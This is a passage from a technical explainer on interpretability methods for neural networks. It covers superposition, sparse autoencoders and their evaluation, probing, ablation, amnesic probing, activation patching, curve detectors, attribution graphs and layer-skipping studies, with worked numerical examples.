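If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the representation is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃. The first unit changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so both are polysemantic. No rotation can fix this, because two axes can't line up with three directions.

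To read a feature back, take the dot product of the representation with its direction and set negative values to zero. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, which is the interference between them:

| Active features | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

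A single active feature comes back perfectly. Two come back at half strength, and three cancel out completely.

Superposition therefore pays only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others, and all three matter equally. The expected squared error of the triangle is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The layer could instead store two features perfectly and always output p for the third, with an expected error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, the triangle's error is 0.017 and the alternative's is 0.09. At p = 0.5, the errors are 0.56 and 0.25, respectively. They are equal at p = 1/3.

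The ReLU matters as much as the rarity. Without it, a single active feature would also produce two false readings of −0.5. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The arrangement seemed to change suddenly, like a phase change in physics. Features that usually occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, and those that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones.

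In n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n, so a wide layer has room for far more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues nevertheless warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their small networks, in which they chose the features themselves.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

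If a layer stores features in superposition, one needs a way to recover their directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's representation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
x̂ = W_D z + b_D,

and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

Each entry of z is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_D is its direction. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises total activation, which pushes most entries of z to zero. Training keeps each column of W_D at length 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the second penalty by shrinking z and enlarging W_D.

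The triangle shows why the penalty helps. A dictionary with the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every point in the plane, but reconstructing w₂ takes activations of 0.5 and 0.87, for a total penalty of 1.37. A dictionary containing w₂ needs only a single activation of 1, for a penalty of 1. When features mostly occur alone, the dictionary with the lowest penalty consists of w₁, w₂ and w₃.

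A sparse autoencoder resembles Olshausen and Field's sparse code for photographs, but its encoder computes the coefficients in one step, whereas they searched for the best coefficients for each patch. It also works on any layer's activations instead of pixels. Newer versions replace the sparsity penalty with a stricter rule, such as TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

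Researchers interpret the features the same way they interpret units, by looking at the inputs that activate them most. For image transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes choosing a patch of one image and finding other images that activate the same features.

### What the features looked like in language models

Early work on small transformers, including *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), found features for specific subjects, such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. By 2024, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

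Heap and colleagues published more ordinary examples from Pythia-6.9b, a language model with 6.9 billion weights. One feature in the eighth layer was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development, which fits its description reasonably well. A feature in the twelfth layer had a long description about punctuation and grammar, but the passages that activated it most included computer code and an unreadable symbol. Seeing only the best examples would give a reader too favourable an impression.

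### Benchmarks and simple probes

For a real network, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with a dictionary. Researchers have mostly relied on how well the autoencoder reconstructs a layer with few active features. One measure, loss recovered, replaces the layer's representation with the reconstruction and checks how well the model still predicts text:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀),

where H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the representation. If these are 3, 3.2 and 10, the score is 0.97.

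Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, note that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly by using a separate feature for every possible representation, which would explain nothing. They tested more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on eight measures, and found that those with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other measures. The Matryoshka type was slightly worse on the traditional measures but substantially better at separating independent concepts. Simpler methods did better than any autoencoder on several of the tasks.

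One of the measures tests for a fault called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. If their directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1, the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations, is 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions needs an activation of only 1.41, which lowers the penalty. Training can therefore produce a "mammal" feature that does not activate on text about pigs. Its top examples would all fit the name "mammal", so they would not show that the name is wrong.

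In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features help with a practical task. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification problems, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and fitted probes to a layer of Gemma-2-9B. The autoencoder probes used only the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, usually the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the layer's ordinary representation.

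To avoid rewarding lucky choices, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose one method for each problem. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options, then compared the test scores. With plenty of data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 problems, and including the probes lowered average performance slightly. Including them did not improve average performance when data were scarce or the classes unbalanced. The probes also did worse than logistic regression when many labels were wrong.

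The probes also often did worse on changed inputs, such as text in another language. This is surprising, because a feature that really stood for a concept should still work after such a change. Irrelevant features explained some of the failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one described as objects and materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUC on the changed data by 0.024.

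These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect a concept when labels for it already exist. They are less relevant to finding concepts nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do. Kantamneni and colleagues mention studies in which autoencoder features helped researchers find and remove bias in a classifier, or revealed unwanted features in a model of human preferences. But they note that each study examined a single example and that some had weak baselines.

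### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues found that features from untrained transformers can score as well as features from trained ones, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to judge what a network has learned. They compared Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights to copies with random weights, and the gap in scores was narrower for larger models. As a control, they gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This supports the idea that features are easy to describe whenever each word has a consistent vector.

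The features themselves were different. One from an untrained copy was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, student essays or vehicle documents. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

−Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature that responds only to "papers" scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens scores 3. In the trained models, the average rose from the early layers to the later ones. In the random copies, it stayed low.

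A high value alone isn't a good sign, because a feature that responds to unrelated words also gets one. The control's features had high values and poor descriptions. Unlike the control, the trained network had some features that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions.

Heap and colleagues say their result shows that average description scores can't establish that sparse autoencoders succeed on trained networks, but doesn't show that they fail. They also cite earlier work that found clearer differences between trained and random models. Description scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and autoencoders extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one.

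### Random directions again

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so each feature was active when a random weighted sum of the units exceeded a learned threshold. The table gives results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

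| Measure | Fully trained | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of a probe on one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The probe result is the most damaging. With 73,728 features to choose from, one will often correlate with a given concept by chance. Using a random encoder also repeats Szegedy and colleagues' experiment in a new form. About 30% of the random encoder's features had descriptions that were right more than 70% of the time.

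Korznikov and colleagues go further and conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders on all the measures. That conclusion rests mostly on a third baseline, which reconstructed 0.79 of the variance and had a description score of 0.88, against 0.90 for full training. In this version the decoder's directions could move during training, as long as their cosine similarity with the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. That leaves a lot of room to learn. A direction at the limit has the form

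0.8r + 0.6u,

where r is the random start and u can be any direction perpendicular to it. Its cosine similarity with a useful feature can therefore reach about 0.6. Among 73,728 directions drawn evenly at random in a layer of this size, which has 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature would typically reach only about 0.09. The third baseline is constrained, but it is hardly random.

Their other experiment used data whose true features were known. They created 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on the sums of the active features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all belonging to the most common features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.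 When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200.

Heap and colleagues got nearly perfect recovery in a similar test, so the difficulty depends on the set-up. Two random directions in n dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√n. If k features of equal strength are active, the interference with any one of them is about √((k − 1)/n), compared with a signal of 1. This gives 0.44 for Korznikov and colleagues' data and 0.13 for Heap and colleagues', which had 256 dimensions and about 5 active features. For the Gemma layer, it gives 0.26, assuming 160 active features. Real layers may therefore be easier than Korznikov and colleagues' test and harder than Heap and colleagues', although real features are not random directions and nobody knows how many are active.

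Even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They recommend treating the learned features as one useful way to break up a representation, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

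### Directions that come with names

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) start from the model's vocabulary, which avoids the problem of describing features. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds one direction per token in each layer. Moving a representation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token at that position or a later one.

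Let h be the residual stream at one position in a given layer, and h_final the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The method computes the matrix

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over many positions in 1,000 texts. It then reads a representation as

softmax(W_U norm(Jh)),

where norm and W_U are the same final steps that the logit lens uses. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing. Unlike the tuned lens's matrix, J isn't fitted to the model's predictions but comes directly from its gradients.

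Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text, but it can also remove real ones. If a direction makes "Paris" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average is zero and the lens doesn't show the effect.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so these directions overlap, as features in superposition do. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few of them are strongly active at once. They define the J-space as the set of representations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions with no negative weights.

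What the lens returns depends on the layer. In roughly the first third of the model, it returns mostly noise. Coherent concepts appear after that, and in the last few layers they give way to the token the model is about to produce. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But in the middle layers, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". None of these words appeared in the final layers, which matches the earlier evidence that the last layers specialise in the immediate output.

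The noise in the early layers is harder to interpret. The lens replaces everything above a layer with a single matrix, an approximation that probably gets worse as it covers more layers, so early layers may hold plenty of information in a form the lens can't decode. Apart from some extensions, the method is also limited to single-token concepts, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space even in the middle layers.

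The "global workspace" in the title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss that comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. The narrower claim, that concepts a model could put into words are easiest to find in a middle band of layers, matters more for judging layers. Gurnee and colleagues support it partly by changing these representations and observing the output. The same kind of test can be applied to any feature.

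### Judging a layer by its directions

Most methods for inspecting units also work for directions. To visualise a direction v, one maximises v · h(x) instead of a single unit's activation, and one can score its invariance or describe its top examples in the same way. But a layer has infinitely many possible directions and only finitely many units, so choosing which directions to examine becomes part of the evaluation.

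If few of a layer's units have a clear meaning, the layer may have learned little, or it may store many clear features in superposition. Effective rank can't show which is true, because it can't exceed the number of units. For example, the three features in the triangle give an effective rank of 2. In a convolutional layer with ReLUs, units are still a sensible place to start, since inspecting them requires no extra training and some of them match concepts well. For a residual stream, it makes more sense to start with directions.

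If an autoencoder doesn't find a feature, that is also weak evidence that the layer lacks it. An autoencoder that reconstructs 85% of a layer's variance leaves out the other 15%, and it is most likely to miss rare features. A linear probe is a better test of whether the layer contains a known property.

A good result from an autoencoder needs more checks than one from a unit, because the autoencoder does some learning of its own. One should train it again from different starting weights and keep the features that reappear, then repeat the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. Comparing the dictionary with random directions in the trained layer tests whether the autoencoder has found better directions than chance would. A feature that passes all these checks is probably a real pattern in the layer's activations, though the later layers may not use it.

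## Does the network use what is found in a layer?

A layer can contain a clear feature that has no effect on the network's output. The AND network from earlier is an example. Its hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂.

The first unit, h₁, responds whenever either pixel is on, and a linear probe can read OR from the hidden layer without error, as h₁ − h₂. But h₁, which the probe needs to read OR, has an outgoing weight of zero, so changing h₁ would not change the network's output.

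When a unit connects directly to the output, its weight shows whether the network uses it. In a large network, a unit's activation passes through many later layers, so researchers change the activation and measure the effect on the output.

### Removing a unit

The simplest such test is ablation. One measures the network's loss or accuracy on test inputs, then measures it again with a unit's activation replaced with a value that doesn't depend on the input. The effect size is the rise in loss or the fall in accuracy. The replacement can be zero, the unit's mean activation over a dataset, or a resampled value, which is its activation on another randomly chosen input.

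The choice matters. These are the average squared errors of the AND network after ablating h₂, if the four inputs are equally likely:

| Replacement for h₂ | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.25 |
| Mean (0.25) | 0.19 |
| Value from a random input | 0.38 |

Ablating h₁ gives an error of 0 in all three cases. Mean ablation does the least damage here, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that means were significantly more damaging than zeros in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that a ReLU often outputs zero, so later layers receive many zeros during training, while a channel fixed at its mean at every position may never occur naturally.

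Ablation can therefore overstate a unit's importance by putting the network into states it was not trained on. In the XOR network, the four inputs produce only three hidden states, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Setting h₂ to zero for the input (1, 1) gives (2, 0), and the output becomes 2, although it is normally 0 or 1. Resampling gives each unit a value it normally takes, but it can still produce combinations that do not normally occur, such as (2, 0).

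Ablation can also understate importance. Suppose two units carry the same signal and the next layer responds if either is active. Removing just one of them changes nothing, even though removing both destroys the signal. Later layers may also make up for some of the loss by responding differently to the altered input. Researchers therefore often remove units cumulatively and plot accuracy against the number removed.

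### Are selective units more important?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether the units that look most meaningful are the ones the network relies on. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

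They then ablated units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet likewise depended no more on selective channels than on others.

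Morcos and colleagues concluded that activation maximisation and other methods that focus on highly selective units may mislead. But class selectivity is a narrow measure, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features. A curve detector may be very selective for curves but hardly selective for any class, since curves appear on cups, wheels and dogs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which ablating units with strong preferences for one orientation hurt accuracy more than ablating units with weak preferences.

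They also warn that redundancy between units makes single-unit ablation hard to interpret, and cite cumulative ablations that suggested selectivity was beneficial after all. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that ablation removes a unit from a network that was trained with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that, in this line of work, encouraging selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while discouraging it made them more robust to natural changes in the images. Its own experiments suggest that selectivity matters for learning during the first epochs (passes through the training data).

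Ablation was more informative about whole networks than about the value of selectivity. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster, as units were removed, than networks trained on true labels. Ablation can therefore distinguish networks that look alike in the first layer, since Chowers and Weiss had found almost the same first-layer energy profiles with random and true labels. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained on true labels, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Networks chosen by this area were, on average, about 1 percentage point less accurate than the best ones. Morcos and colleagues caution that this still needs checking on more complicated datasets.

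### Erasing a property from a layer

A property may be spread over many units, in which case removing single units won't show whether the network uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erase the property from the whole layer instead. They train a linear probe to predict it, remove the directions that the probe uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. For a probe with a single direction w, each removal is

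h ← h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.

In the earlier example, the difference between two units' activations indicates a dog. With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, −1), the formula gives (2, 2), which removes the difference but keeps the sum at 4.

The remaining layers then run on the altered representation. One measures the effect as the drop in the network's accuracy and compares it with the drop after removing the same number of random directions. If removing random directions lowers accuracy as much, the test provides no evidence that the network uses the property.

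Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's final representation, just before it predicts a word. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. The task was easy because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
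| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet erasing this information did no harm. Erasing part-of-speech information did a lot of harm, far more than erasing random directions did. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the later computation uses the property the probe finds. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

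They also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but their evidence for this is weak. Erasing these relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representation, which left so little that random removal was nearly as destructive. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, as in its training, erasure and random removal both left an accuracy of 4.7%, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. They also gave the network the correct labels back and retrained the final step. This restored accuracy for parts of speech but only brought it to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the erasure had removed other information as well.

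Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance. The paper prints the rank correlation as 8.5, which is impossible, but the figures in its table give −0.09. With only six properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the contrast between individual properties is better evidence than the correlation.

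*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduced the results closely enough to support the same overall account. It recommends newer erasure methods that remove the target more precisely, which should reduce the problem with grammatical relations. These methods still remove only what a linear probe can find, so any nonlinear layers that follow may be able to use the property in some other form.

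### Copying an activation from one run into another

Activation patching avoids artificial values by copying an activation from one run of the network into another. One chooses two inputs that differ in the property of interest and runs the network on the first, the source, storing its activations. One then runs the network on the second, the base, but replaces one unit, direction or layer with the stored value and lets the later layers continue as usual. A common effect size is

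(y_patched − y_base) / (y_source − y_base),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it produces the source's output.

For the AND network, suppose the source is (1, 1), with hidden state (2, 1), and the base is (0, 1), with hidden state (1, 0). Copying h₂ into the base gives (1, 1) and an output of 1, so the effect is 1. Copying h₁ instead gives (2, 0) and an output of 0, so the effect is 0. The test correctly identifies h₂ as the unit that the network uses.

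With the same two inputs, the XOR network's output should change from 1 to 0. Copying h₂ alone gives an output of 1 − 2 = −1, an effect of 2, and copying h₁ alone gives an output of 2, an effect of −1. Only copying both gives an effect of 1. The network uses both units, but neither unit's individual effect measures its share of the change in output.

### Waking a dormant path

Patching a direction instead of a unit can make the network do something it never does by itself. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. One version of such a network has the hidden state and output

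h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The first unit follows the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third affects the output.

Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their difference is (4, 0, 4). If we patch only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, we add the part of the difference that lies along it, which is (2, 2, 0). The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's. The patch produces this output by using variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, so the direction only appears to carry the network's information about x.

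Makelov and colleagues propose removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again. In the example this leaves (0, 1, 0), and the patch does nothing because h₂ is 0 in both runs. If the effect had survived, it would have been evidence against an illusion. One can also check how much real activations vary along the connected part, and in this example they don't vary at all.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives figures from an experiment on a language model that had to choose between two names to complete a sentence. Patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Checking that the edited activations have a normal size wouldn't catch the problem, because the edit is never larger than the difference between the two real states. In the toy network, it is only half as large.

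Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. The XOR network gives some reason to be cautious about calling them illusions, because copying h₂ had twice the effect of copying the whole layer, and h₂ is not dormant. *Whose Effect Is It?* also notes that patching a direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine had a larger effect than patching the whole state. A dormant path is therefore only one possible explanation when copying part of a layer and copying the whole layer have different effects, and such a difference is a reason to run the further checks.

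### The curve detectors, from pictures to replacement

Each of these tests can go wrong, so the most convincing cases combine several kinds of evidence. The best-documented case concerns ten units in the fifth layer of InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) claims that each unit responds to curves of a particular orientation.

The researchers first used activation maximisation, which always produced curves, even when they rewarded variety in the images. They then studied one unit closely using real images sampled from the whole range of its activations. Many of the images with the highest activations showed clocks, so the top examples alone could have suggested that the unit detected clocks. To find out which part of an image mattered, they multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight into the unit. Visualising the result showed that the unit was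 responding to the clocks' curved rims.

Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He marked whether each contained a suitable curve, an imperfect one, no curve, or a curve facing more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation. These groups separated well by activation. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation, after weighting each level of activation by how often it occurs. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45%, which came from images with other labels, to labelling errors and noise. Visualisation did reveal faint curves in many of those images, but it is not ideal that the only labeller was also testing his own theory.

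The tuning curves are stronger evidence. When the researchers rotated images, each unit's response rose and fell around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response fell, another's rose. They also generated thousands of curve drawings by computer, varying orientation and radius. The best drawings activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the corner became rounder. The tests also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a drawing could alter the response by several standard deviations.

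The next step was to examine the weights. Gabor filters feed line detectors, which feed small, early curve detectors. A curve unit has positive weights from the line and early curve detectors that lie along its arc and match the arc's angle at that point. Curve units for other orientations have the same arrangement of weights, rotated.

If this account is right, someone should be able to write the weights without training. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides by Olah from 2020, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the program's units with the trained ones on drawn curves and finds that they respond approximately alike across a range of radii and orientations. The replacement handled colour and texture less well. Still, a mistaken theory of the weights would probably not have produced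 working curve detectors, so this is a much harder test than recognising a curve in a picture.

This tests how the units work, but not how much the final classification depends on them. Testing that dependence requires an intervention like another one Olah reports, in which removing a unit that detected heads and necks facing right caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The slides don't give an error rate.

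*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that the curve units are fragments of one continuous orientation feature, which a group of directions can represent together, so ten separate units may not be the most natural description. Sparse autoencoder features split the orientation feature in the same way. The curve project took months instead of the expected week, and by Olah's count the team understood only about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units well.

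### Tracing influence through a language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses attribution graphs, which automate part of this work for language models. The method first trains a cross-layer transcoder to replace the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but each of its features reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones.

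For a single prompt, the method keeps the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original run and adds error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. With these fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is simply

activation of the first × weight from the first to the second.

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 into a feature that promotes "Austin", the link between them has a strength of 2 × 1.5 = 3. Removing weak links leaves a graph from the prompt to the answer. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph went through features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirmed that it used the intermediate step of identifying the state.

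The researchers note that a graph doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another, because attention patterns are held fixed. They also note that the error terms stand for unexplained computation, and that the replacement may reach the same output in a different way than the model does. They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are successes rather than typical cases.

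### Removing whole layers

Mechanisms that run through several layers suggest that language models need their depth, but experiments that remove layers seem to suggest otherwise. One can skip a transformer layer by leaving out what it adds to the residual stream, or swap two adjacent layers by running them in the opposite order. A probe can't show whether a layer does anything, because even if the layer added nothing, a probe on its output would score as well as one on the layer before it.

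*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reviews the earlier evidence. Lad and colleagues found that skipping a layer or swapping neighbouring layers does little harm to a model, except at the beginning and end of the network. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with no significant effect on MMLU, though performance on mathematics fell.

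How much a model suffers from losing layers depends heavily on the test. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), models that lose 20–25% of their layers keep over 80% of their original accuracy on classification benchmarks, but don't consistently do so on problems that require writing out several steps. Keeping 80% is a generous standard, since a model that falls from 70% to 56% meets it. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing early layers caused sharp losses, while the importance of deeper layers depended on the task.

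Csordás and colleagues looked at what skipping a layer does to the layers after it. Let c be a later layer's normal contribution to the residual stream and c′ its contribution after the skip. Their effect size is

‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖.

To test whether later layers use a layer's output, one can skip that layer and measure how much each later layer's contribution changes. If the change is 0, the later layer does exactly what it would have done anyway. In Llama 3.1 70B, tested on ten mathematical word problems, skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions a lot, and skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Skipping second-half layers only for earlier words had almost no effect on later words, apart from a few layers near the top.

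In the experiments, the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the word that the model is currently predicting, although the paper's abstract says that skipping the second half of the layers has a much smaller effect on output predictions. The late layers seem to refine the current prediction separately instead of building on one another. Csordás and colleagues call this wasteful, because most uses of a model depend on only its top few choices. But the model was trained to predict the whole distribution accurately, so these layers are unused only in the sense that they don't compute intermediate results for later steps.

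The models didn't use later layers more for harder problems, whether the difficulty came from the level of a mathematics problem or the number of facts to combine. The researchers also fitted linear maps from each layer of a small Qwen model to each layer of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. This result is less decisive because total prediction error, like CKA, depends mostly on the strongest directions.

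Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached similar conclusions for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The proportion of layers that did effective work stayed about the same as models grew, and it was no higher in versions trained to reason at length. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) proposes that most layers act like members of an ensemble whose estimates are averaged. If 40 layers each contributed an independent estimate with the same variance, removing one would raise the variance of the average from 1/40 to 1/39 of a single estimate's variance, an increase of less than 3%. Each layer would look dispensable on its own, although removing many would do real harm.

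Other results don't show a simple split between an active first half and an inactive second half. *Void in Language Models* (2025) estimates that Qwen2.5-7B used about 30% of its layers on MMLU, while Mistral-7B used about 71%. In the Qwen model, the least active layers were in the middle, around layers 10 to 13 of 28. The study uses its own criterion for when a layer counts as active, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the effects of skipping layers.

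Training also seems to affect how a model uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps, while a fine-tuned Llama model mostly didn't. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) studied GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task. When training preserved their general language ability, the models didn't reach plausible answers earlier on easier problems, but they used more of their early layers to combine information on harder ones. A layer in one of these models may therefore go unused because of how the model was trained, rather than because of a limit in its architecture.
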